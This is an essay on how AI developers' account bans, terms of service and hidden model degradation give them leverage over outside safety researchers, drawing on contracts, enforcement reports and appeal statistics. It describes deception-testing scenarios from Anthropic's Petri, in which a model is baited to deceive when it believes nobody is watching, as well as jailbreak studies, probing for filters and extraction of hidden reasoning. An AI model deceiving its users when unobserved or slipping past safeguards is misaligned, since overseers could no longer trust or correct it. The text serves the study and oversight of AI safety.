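# Revocable model access and account enforcement as leverage over outside AI safety researchers

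## Outside researchers and the accounts they depend on

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep those models on their own servers and let people use them through accounts. Many of the people who test the models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour work outside these companies, at universities, nonprofits and newspapers, or at home in their spare time, and they need accounts too. A model's developer (the company that trained it and controls access to it) writes the rules for those accounts and can restrict or close them. Developers want this power so they can stop people using a model for fraud or weapons, but it also applies to the researchers who check developers' claims about safety.

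To find out whether a model will deceive the people it works for, a researcher has to build a situation in which deception would benefit the model, and keep the model from noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this kind of work. The researcher writes a short instruction in plain English. An AI model called the auditor then invents the files, tools and characters that the scenario needs and talks to the model under test over many turns, and another model scores the transcript. One sample instruction has the auditor pose as a partner in a wealth management firm, plant a file about a coming update that will push every client into high-risk investments, and let the model believe that nobody can see what it does with its files. Another has the auditor request a practical plan to murder a professional rival, presented as help with a piece of fiction. If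 the model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Anthropic ran 111 of these instructions against 14 models with five different auditors, for a total of 555 conversations per model.

To the developer, this looks like a user who lies about who they are, asks how to kill someone and tries again after each refusal, hundreds of times. A person trying to break the model's safeguards would send much the same messages. *DecepEval* (2026), another set of deception tests, acknowledges in its ethics statement that some of its prompts describe concealment and misrepresentation and could help someone draw unsafe outputs from a model. So the developer has to guess the sender's purpose, often from little more than the text. Even a developer that supports outside research can mistake it for misuse. Anthropic, for example, released its tool because it wants more people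 to audit models.

### Closed models and open weights

Tools like this one reach a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers. Each request carries a secret key that identifies the account. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so using it requires some kind of account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

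A ban from a website usually takes away less than a ban from a closed AI model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a search engine works without an account and many social media posts are public, whereas a closed model requires an account and shows its answers only to the person who asked. Someone banned from a social network can often still read public posts or ask a friend to, but a researcher banned from a closed model must rely on someone with a working account to put questions to it.

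A developer has much less to withdraw when researchers can download its model. Longpre and colleagues found that outside red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws) focused mostly on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's. They attributed Llama's popularity to its downloadable weights. A researcher can attack a copy on her own machine and has no account to lose. Meta's licence does let it revoke the right to use the model, which matters legally but doesn't stop the downloaded copy from working.

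Open-weight models can't replace closed ones in all of this research, mainly because finding a flaw in Llama doesn't establish whether ChatGPT has the same flaw, and far more people may be exposed to ChatGPT. *LH-Deception* (2025) measured how often models deceive over long tasks. Alongside open models, it included at least seven closed models from four developers, which researchers could not have downloaded to test.

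Open weights also help less if the researcher lacks the hardware to run them, because she then has to rent the model from a hosting company and depends on an account again. OpenRouter, for example, resells access to many companies' models through one API. Its *Red Teaming* page bars customers from adversarial testing without prior approval, on the grounds that most model and provider terms don't support it, and lists a ban from the whole platform among the possible penalties. Researchers who use an intermediary are also still subject to the developer's own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, covers people who reach its Claude models through cloud providers and resellers.

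### Who the researchers are and what they lose

"Outside researcher" covers people in very different positions.

| Researcher | How they hold access | What they lose first |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account holder | An ordinary sign-up with an email address and a card | The running experiment, prepaid credit and saved conversations, with no contact at the company to ask for help |
| Academic group | A shared account, sometimes with free research credits | Colleagues' projects on the same account, and the extra run that a journal's reviewer asks for |
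| Contracted evaluator | An agreement with the developer, sometimes covering unreleased models | Access that money can't buy elsewhere, and the chance to pursue a worrying result |
| Security tester | An ordinary account, sometimes under a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) | The means to check whether the developer's fix works |
| Journalist | An ordinary account | The means to repeat a test before publication, or after the company disputes it |

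Researchers with connections to AI companies are better protected from account enforcement than those without. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) say in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of the published academic work comes from laboratories with direct links to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. When a filter misfires, a contracted evaluator can presumably call someone, while an anonymous account holder has to fill in a form.

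A contracted evaluator has more to lose than an ordinary customer. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models with the guardrails removed and access to its internal monitoring models. An ordinary customer can't get any of that, and an evaluator who falls out with the developer can't replace it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research among the other groups with deeper access, but describes third-party access in general as something that "remains dependent on developer discretion". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states that outside evaluations typically happen when the company opts in or pays.

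When a developer closes a researcher's account, the most immediate loss is the experiment in progress. *LH-Deception* put each model through 20 trials, using the same random seeds so that every model faced identical sequences of events. If one developer had closed the account at trial eight, the comparison would have lacked the rest of that model's results, and testing another developer's model could not have replaced them.

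Researchers who lose access to a model also lose the ability to replicate results that depend on it. The best numbers on this come from model retirement, when a developer withdraws an old model from everybody. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. Commercial API models accounted for 77.7% of them, and in 41.6% of all mentions the model had a confirmed retirement date within 730 days of the paper's publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) returned in August to fifteen models it had measured in May and June of the same year, and ten were no longer available. These cases show how quickly a result becomes impossible to check once access ends, although they were not enforcement and targeted nobody. A ban has the same effect on one research group overnight, but other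 groups can still run the test if they have accounts and are willing to risk them.

Losing access probably does the most harm to follow-up work, since surprising results especially need to be checked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company agree on their access rights before the review begins. Otherwise the company might restrict access midway or keep them from following up on a concerning finding.

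Longpre and colleagues stress that researchers use the same accounts for a range of other AI work, so losing an account can disrupt that work too. In Anthropic's pilot, five closed models from three developers served as auditors and judges, so a group that lost its OpenAI account might be unable to repeat a study of a Google model. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for programmers, warns that repeated violations can lead to an entire organisation losing access, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* page says that closure, as a last resort for serious violations, may extend to "other Google services". One user, in a forum post titled *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, claims to have lost more than two years of work and research along with prepaid credit, and says that OpenAI acknowledged the ban as an error. This unverified claim illustrates the kind of loss a ban can cause, but is not evidence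 of how often it happens.

### Four things a developer can do

A developer can refuse access from the start by rejecting an application to a research programme, leaving it unanswered, or declining to serve a whole country. People who are refused access sometimes turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers' deceptive claims about which model they provide, treats undisclosed use of resellers as a threat to reproducibility. It suggests that co-authors in supported regions run the queries through official access instead.

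A developer can also send a warning without restricting the account, as OpenAI did in 2024 to users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning. A researcher who gets such a warning learns that the company has noticed her and may penalize her if she continues.

Most people who worry about losing access are thinking of suspension or closure. The developer stops serving requests from the account, temporarily or permanently, and may or may not give the user a reason and a way to appeal.

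The developer can also leave the account open and change what the model does for that user. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) separates rules about user behaviour from rules about model behaviour. Here the developer responds to the user's apparent behaviour by changing the model's. The change can be mild, such as a delay before the answer appears, or it can be a fallback to a weaker model than the one the user chose.

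In June 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company planned to degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Critics objected that academics would not be able to benchmark the model. Anthropic apologised and, as Fortune (2026) reported, decided to make the safeguards visible. The objection seems right about hidden safeguards, and it would apply to safety tests as much as to benchmarks. A researcher knows when a developer has refused, warned or suspended her, but she may not know when it has secretly weakened the model, and she may publish results from the weakened model as if they described the full one.

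Later sections take these four in turn.

### Leverage, and three claims about it

All four give the developer leverage, meaning the ability to influence what people do because it can withdraw something they need, whether or not it intends to use that ability. A developer may never have heard of a particular researcher and may sincerely want more outside testing, but the researcher may still drop an experiment because she can't do without her account. Longpre and colleagues liken the result to companies gatekeeping research "whether intentional or not". The strength of the leverage depends on the researcher's alternatives. Someone who works on downloaded models and uses Claude only to tidy up code would lose little if her account were closed.

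Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, turn the same idea into a test. They count a resource as the evaluator's own only if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw it at its discretion. A philanthropic grant passes this test, while a company's free credits pass only in part. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that no team that designed its own evaluations but didn't control the infrastructure got beyond partial independence. This result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to test adversarially without risking access as one of the marks of independence. The test is still useful because anyone can apply it by reading the terms of an arrangement, without guessing at motives.

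Arguments about this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that developers can cut researchers off, that they have done so, and that they have done so because of what those researchers found.

That the power exists is not in serious dispute. OpenAI and Google describe it in their own documentation.

Developers appear to have used account enforcement on researchers, though this is hard to establish from outside. Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, people doing public-interest research had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check those cases or work out a rate. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their broader description of the field is based on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and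 they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was put off doing the research at all.

The claim about motive needs much more evidence. The prompts that produce an embarrassing finding are often the ones an abuse filter is meant to catch, so a suspension soon after a discovery would be expected even if nobody at the company had read the research. Better evidence would be a suspension that came after publication when the testing itself had drawn no response, other users who sent the same prompts and kept their accounts, or an internal message giving the reason. Klyman and colleagues write that companies are "implicitly threatening to ban" researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and they support this by pointing out that the terms of service prohibit the research. That shows that researchers who break the terms risk a ban, but not that any company has banned someone for a correct finding.

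## What the terms forbid and how much discretion they leave

A developer's power over an account rests on a contract that the user accepts when signing up. Individuals who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026. Businesses and programmers who use the API accept a separate services agreement, whose current version dates from May 2025 or later. Both contracts bind customers to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. OpenAI published the latest version of that policy on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, likewise include its Acceptable Use Policy.

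### Ordinary studies that break the rules

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. OpenAI's current terms are specific enough that individual clauses can be matched to particular studies.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a typical study, researchers rewrite a forbidden request in many ways and count how often the model complies. OpenAI forbids both individuals and API customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its usage policy separately forbids "circumventing our safeguards". Under a literal reading, the researchers break these rules the first time a jailbreak works.

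The usage policy also bans using OpenAI's services for "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, which was already in the October 2025 version of its *Usage policies*. If it means testing OpenAI's own models without an invitation, it covers most of what outside researchers do, including an audit with Anthropic's Petri tool. It could instead mean using ChatGPT to probe other people's systems without their permission. That reading fits the ban on breaking into other people's systems in the same list, but the item right after "unsolicited safety testing" concerns OpenAI's own safeguards, which favours the first reading. Further down, OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only "within these boundaries". A researcher who wants to be certain of complying has to assume that the ban on safety testing applies to her.

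OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models and algorithms, except where the law protects such attempts. Longpre and colleagues write that when a request to a closed model fails, testers often can't easily tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the website cut off the answer. A researcher who sends pairs of slightly different prompts to find out is arguably trying to discover an underlying component.

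The new usage policy adds a ban on extracting "protected reasoning" by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards. Protected reasoning is the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers, which OpenAI keeps hidden. Researchers studying whether a model's stated reasons match its actual reasoning would want this text.

OpenAI also forbids individuals to extract output "automatically or programmatically". A script that submits a thousand questions through the ChatGPT website breaks this rule. The API is meant for scripts, and its contract bans only extraction that the service doesn't permit. But answers from the API may differ from what a ChatGPT user sees, so the rule mostly affects studies of the consumer product.

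Some less obvious clauses also restrict research. Individuals must register with accurate information, so a journalist breaches the terms by opening an account as a fourteen-year-old to test the protections for children. Individuals also may not present a model's output as human writing, as some persuasion experiments do to their participants. Neither individuals nor API customers may share login details, so a student who borrows her supervisor's login puts the supervisor's account at risk.

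### The no-competition clause

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* forbid individuals to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A much more detailed usage policy takes effect in November. It forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or their output to produce training material for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's. The ban covers training data, tasks, grading criteria, labels, scores and corrections. It also covers evaluation output that someone later uses or supplies for such training.

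Suppose a researcher has an OpenAI model score ten thousand answers from various chatbots for honesty. She may publish a comparison of the chatbots, because OpenAI permits benchmarking. If she uses the model through the API, she may also train a classifier on the scores, a small model that sorts answers into honest and dishonest, because the API contract makes an exception for models that mainly categorise data. But the exception ends if she distributes the classifier to third parties, so she can't release it for other researchers to check or use. If she or a colleague uses the scores to make an open-weight chatbot more honest, whether the terms allow it depends on whether OpenAI would regard that chatbot as a substitute for its own. A small academic model probably isn't one, but OpenAI sets no threshold of size or popularity.

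The policy leaves her position unclear if she publishes the scores and a rival company trains on them. OpenAI bans supplying output "for those training purposes", which suggests the purpose matters, but it also says the restrictions apply to people who don't train the resulting model themselves. A cautious researcher might keep her data private, which would make her results harder to verify.

OpenAI defends the clause on safety grounds, arguing that training on its output can pass on a model's capabilities without the safeguards. That is a reasonable worry about a rival copying a dangerous skill. But the clause applies equally to someone who trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and the worry is a weaker reason to restrict that work.

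In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, the restriction depends more on why the customer uses the service. Customers may not use it to build a competing product, which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or support anyone else's attempt to do any of these things. Measuring how often Claude lies isn't building a competing product, so the competition clause should not affect most evaluations, but it does affect researchers who train models as part of their safety work.

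### Getting permission

Researchers can ask for an exemption from OpenAI's usage policy, which allows case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" whose otherwise prohibited uses would benefit society. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it plans to do, and what safeguards and compliance commitments it offers. It may require written terms, and the exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy's only worked example is national security and law enforcement. The policy doesn't include an application form, a timetable or a promise to explain refusals, so a university group with no contacts at the company would have trouble knowing how to apply. Developers' safe-harbour policies, where they exist, offer another kind of protection.

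Security specialists have a more defined route. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue on 10 August 2026 to give them a model with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work. OpenAI recommended it for finding software vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malicious programs and responding to incidents. Recommending the model for examining other software doesn't amount to permission to attack the model itself.

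OpenAI can change the terms for users it has already approved. Infobae reports that, within three months of the launch, OpenAI told individual members that they would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November. Their keys will still work, but the model will refuse cybersecurity requests as it usually does. OpenAI also said it would train on their sessions from 29 November, even if they had opted out of training. After they objected, it promised a way to opt out. Business accounts keep their API access and are exempt from the training change.

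### Who can end the account, and how

OpenAI's power to end an account depends on where the customer lives and which contract applies. The *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain the same research-related bans as the terms for other countries but give OpenAI less discretion.

| | Individuals elsewhere | Individuals in Europe | API and business customers |
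|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A breach, a legal duty, or use that "could cause risk or harm" to anyone | The same | For suspension: any breach, a legal duty or a security emergency. For termination: chiefly a material breach not corrected within 30 days of written notice |
| Standard for the decision | OpenAI "determines" that a ground applies | OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" | No separate standard for deciding that a breach has occurred |
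| Advance notice | None promised for a breach | Reasonable efforts before termination, with exceptions | Reasonable efforts before suspension, with exceptions |
| Refund | None, unless the law requires one | None promised after a closure | None, unless the law or the contract provides one |
| Outside challenge | Individual arbitration, in most cases | Local courts | Individual arbitration, in most cases |

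For individuals outside Europe, OpenAI decides whether a breach occurred and then hears the appeal. It also caps its liability to them at the greater of $100 or the amount they paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. A researcher who lost a year of work could win a claim against OpenAI and still recover very little of the work's value.

The 30-day correction period in the API contract applies only to termination. OpenAI can suspend an API customer for any violation, without warning if it considers immediate action reasonably necessary. It promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, but if the problem is a jailbreak study, resolving it presumably means stopping the study.

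OpenAI has made it easier to suspend these customers and harder to terminate their agreements. An older, undated version of its *Business Terms* allowed OpenAI to suspend or terminate for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the issue first. The newer agreement no longer requires violations to be repeated or material before OpenAI suspends, but it gives customers 30 days before OpenAI terminates for breach. The change is probably worse for researchers overall, since a suspension of a few weeks can ruin an experiment as thoroughly as termination.

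Anthropic's business customers face similar terms. According to the partial copy in *Provision record*, by the contract-terms tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic can suspend customers who breach its policies or the no-competition clause. It can also suspend them if the cost of providing the service increases materially, which has nothing to do with their conduct. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of suspension, including lost data.

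The rules can also change partway through a study. OpenAI gives individuals at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm their position, and other changes take effect when it posts them. API customers who have negotiated and signed an order form mostly keep the earlier rules for that order. Customers who bought access through an automated web page, probably including most academics, don't get this protection.

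### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers on whether they disclosed their enforcement process, gave reasons for their enforcement actions and offered an appeal.

| Developer | Process disclosed | Reasons given | Appeal offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Partly |
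| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

None of the seven fully met the standard for giving reasons or allowing appeals. Meta's row matters less because researchers didn't need an account to test Llama.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated on 4 May, describes a mix of automated detection and human review, and lists the penalties and the factors the company weighs, such as severity and earlier violations.

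OpenAI's policies previously did not provide for giving users reasons, but now they do to some extent. OpenAI states in the same document that it "may notify" users with details and reasons, which leaves it free not to. In a November 2026 help page, it tells users more definitely that a closure notice contains the reason, but the page also has instructions for people who lost their accounts without receiving one.

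OpenAI's appeals process has become more concrete, although the right to appeal predates the comparison. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) reports that OpenAI added this right to its terms in November 2023, in the same revision that banned circumventing security measures. Users can now appeal warnings as well as account closures, through a link in the notice or a form, and OpenAI promises to reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI now deserves a "yes" on whether an appeal exists, though it sets no deadline for its reply.

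Anthropic's "no" on appeals also seems out of date. No AI Lockout, an anonymous website, reports that Anthropic publishes a table of figures on account lockouts and appeals and that OpenAI has no comparable table. If so, outsiders can learn more about how often appeals succeed at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

### Broad rules, enforced selectively

A broad rule that a company enforces only sometimes gives it more discretion than a narrow rule it always enforces. Suppose fifty research groups run the same jailbreak test on an OpenAI model and OpenAI suspends one. That group broke the terms, so OpenAI can justify the suspension without explaining why it left the other forty-nine alone. If the terms forbade only publishing working instructions for a weapon, most of the groups would clearly have complied, and OpenAI would have no breach to cite against them. Each group could also have checked its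 plans against the terms in advance.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, failing to enforce a rule does not waive the company's right to enforce it later, so a researcher who has run jailbreak tests for three years without a complaint has no more contractual protection than one who starts today. The European requirement that OpenAI act reasonably and objectively might help someone it singled out, but she would need to know how it had treated others.

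Selective enforcement has a benefit for researchers. If OpenAI strictly enforced its present terms, it would have to shut down most outside jailbreak research. But researchers have no way to know beforehand whether OpenAI will tolerate a particular study.

The strongest reason for a developer to write broad rules is that narrow ones are easier to evade. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that over two days in July 2026, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts, all following a pattern meant to draw out the model's protected reasoning. OpenAI believes the aim was to train another model. The operators manipulated conversations, in some cases by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asking the model to decode it in another. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases, so a rule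 that banned only those things wouldn't have covered what they did.

This is a good argument for a broad ban, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gives so little detail about permission for good-faith testing. OpenAI wrote a specific exception for customers who train classifiers, so it can attach conditions to a general ban. An exception for safety testers would be harder to police, because the people behind those 4,000 accounts could have called themselves researchers too. OpenAI would need a way to check who was asking, such as advance registration or a university vouching for its staff.

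## From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Enforcement usually begins with software that scans a user's messages with very little information about the user. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers during a conversation, each a Claude model prompted or trained to recognise a particular kind of violation, such as an attempt to write malware.

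Anthropic can respond to a flagged prompt without affecting the account, by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing directions that Claude receives along with the user's message) or by stopping Claude from answering. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may also temporarily make its filters more sensitive for a user who keeps breaking the rules, then relax them after a period with few or no violations. A week-long study could therefore trigger the stricter filters partway through, and its later results would come from a more heavily guarded model than its earlier ones.

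### How flags add up

Developers also watch whole accounts, because people who want forbidden help often ask for it in pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the job into small tasks and spread them over several sessions. To catch such patterns, Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions, then examines the summaries together. It also compares an account's activity with typical use and looks for sudden spikes.

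Anthropic's older, undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes how this leads to penalties. Anthropic keeps metrics on users who violate its policies, and "rules and thresholds" trigger automated actions and reviews. Human reviewers audit the automated systems and decide the edge cases.

Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for the whole account. If five students share a laboratory's account and each runs a modest jailbreak test, their flags presumably count together. Customers can attach a scrambled ID for each user to their requests, which Anthropic says lets it pinpoint violations more precisely. A research group could use these IDs to separate its red teamers' requests from everyone else's, although Anthropic doesn't promise to limit enforcement to the red teamers.

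OpenAI may warn users for trying to bypass safety filters or for "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns", which could describe almost any large automated experiment. For some violations, OpenAI gives the user a deadline to correct the problem before it closes the account. It also says that discussing a sensitive topic won't by itself get a user permanently banned.

| Step | What the developers' help pages explain | What they leave out |
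|---|---|---|
| Flag | Classifiers check messages against the usage policy | How often the classifiers misfire, and on whom |
| Accumulation | Anthropic counts violations across an API account | The thresholds, and how long a flag counts |
| Warning | Users can contest a warning | How many warnings come before a suspension |
| Suspension or closure | The general grounds, such as repeated violations | How much a research purpose counts in the user's favour |
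| Appeal | A form or a link in the notice | The standard for overturning a decision, and a deadline for the answer |

Developers have good reason to keep the thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. But the secrecy also means that researchers who want to avoid enforcement have to guess where the thresholds are.

### What enforcement is for

Much of the activity Anthropic describes is serious. Its September 2026 report covers a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group then test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group.

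Distillation, training one model on another's output, accounts for the largest operations. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic's allegation, and outsiders can't inspect the request metadata and other account evidence behind it. By September, Anthropic had reported a campaign of over 151 million exchanges by people affiliated with Alibaba between May and July.

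The February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. Running Anthropic's 555 Petri conversations against one Claude model would produce more than that, because each conversation has many turns. So the volume on a single account can't distinguish a distiller from a safety researcher. Anthropic relies more on signs of coordination, such as hundreds of accounts that send variations of the same prompt, or accounts that share payment methods and send synchronized requests. A researcher with one account wouldn't fit that pattern.

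She might still fit other parts of the description. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which researchers also do when they study whether a model's explanations are honest. The prompts also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, as researchers do when they use a model as a judge. Anthropic has built detection for requests to write out reasoning, in the form used to produce training data. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes. It says these, along with startup accounts, were the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

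Bans do limited damage to an organised operation. One unofficial reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and could replace any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic moved to a second pool. A researcher who signed up under her own name has no spare accounts, so a ban can harm her more than it harms the people it was designed to stop.

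Intent is harder to judge in biology. The September report describes five cases of research that could help treat disease or cause it. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

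Two other cases involved research on venoms and toxins that the scientists presented as largely therapeutic. Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let this work through because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It writes that in highly technical fields it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and it doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names because identifying them could expose them to harm. A scientist would probably not want to be named in coverage with headlines like Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

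A developer that can't establish a user's intent can therefore close the account for a reason that is easier to prove. For these scientists, that reason was their location. A red teamer could lose her account under any of the broad rules against testing safeguards, which she breaks whatever her intentions.

Anthropic concludes that it needs information about the account and the institution behind it to tell whether a user is legitimate. It already takes applications for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, though a researcher who tests models for deception would not obviously belong in either programme. Credentials also don't prove that someone is legitimate. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

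### Why an accurate classifier can flag most red teamers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers and 200 to red teamers. Its classifier flags 95% of attackers and 1% of ordinary users. It also flags 90% of red teamers, because they send much the same prompts as attackers.

| Invented group | Accounts | Flagged at least once | Flagged ten times or more |
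|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 998,800 | 9,988 | 50 |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Red teamers | 200 | 180 | 170 |

If every flag on a red teamer counts as a mistake, the classifier classifies 99% of accounts correctly. But fewer than one in ten of the accounts it flags belong to attackers. This is the base-rate problem, which arises here because 1% of a very large group is still a lot of people.

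The developer can deal with most of it by acting only on accounts with ten or more flags. Ordinary users rarely get that many, so nearly four in five of the remaining accounts belong to attackers. But red teamers send suspicious prompts all day, and 170 of the 200 still meet that threshold. Their share of the flagged accounts rises from under 2% to about 17%. Waiting for repeated flags therefore does almost nothing to protect people whose work consists of sending suspicious prompts.

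The developer might not notice. If the classifier flagged all 200 red teamers instead of 180, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.002 percentage points. The true rates may be very different, but a developer would have to measure the rate for red teamers separately to find out.

A human reviewer could clear the red teamers, but she often can't tell that they are testing safety. Writing "this is a safety test" in the prompts spoils the test, and attackers can write the same thing.

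Tightening a classifier against a known attack also makes it flag more harmless work. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on routine programming. To check the 99% figure, an outside researcher would have to send the jailbreak many times.

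### What the appeal figures can and can't tell

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from updates the company posted in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

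| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

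In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It gives no reason for either increase. The distillation campaigns it has described involved thousands or tens of thousands of accounts, so they explain little of the increase of ten million in banned accounts. Other fraud may explain more of it.

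The share of all bans that were wrong may differ from 10.6%, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of the people Anthropic bans. Someone who runs a network of fake accounts has little reason to appeal when he can open another, so appeals may come disproportionately from people with a real grievance. That would make 10.6% too high for bans as a whole. But some people whom Anthropic banned by mistake will have gone to a competitor without appealing.

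The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans, but that would be the error rate only if every unappealed ban was correct. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. Neither assumption is believable, and the table doesn't include enough information to choose a figure in between.

The success rate of appeals would rise if Anthropic banned more people by mistake, but also if its reviewers became more lenient or faster. Some appeals decided in one half-year probably concern bans from the half-year before, especially as Anthropic's help page warns of slower replies than normal. The table doesn't divide bans by reason, so it can't show whether red teamers fared better or worse than anyone else.

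Figures from other developers would help, but OpenAI has no such table, according to No AI Lockout. For Google, there is an anecdote but no total. In the forum post *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool writes that Google promised to reactivate his account within 24 to 72 hours of his appeal, but he was still waiting after more than 90 hours.

When users appeal, OpenAI asks them to explain why the penalty was a mistake and, if someone else used the account, when that happened and how they have secured it. These questions suit someone whose account was hijacked better than a red teamer, who did send the prompts. She has to argue that her purpose excuses them, possibly to someone who has no instructions about research.

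She may also have trouble recovering her evidence. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. The restricted data could include the transcripts that broke the rules, which are the results of a jailbreak study.

### Two mistakes in April 2026

Two cases in April 2026 show how Anthropic's process can fail people with no connection to safety research. On 17 April the company cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, along with more than 60 staff accounts. Belo's chief technology officer, Patricio Molina, posted Anthropic's email, which NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes at length. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had found "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them to validate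 the finding. Molina said he had no idea which rule the firm had broken, and the email offered only an appeal form.

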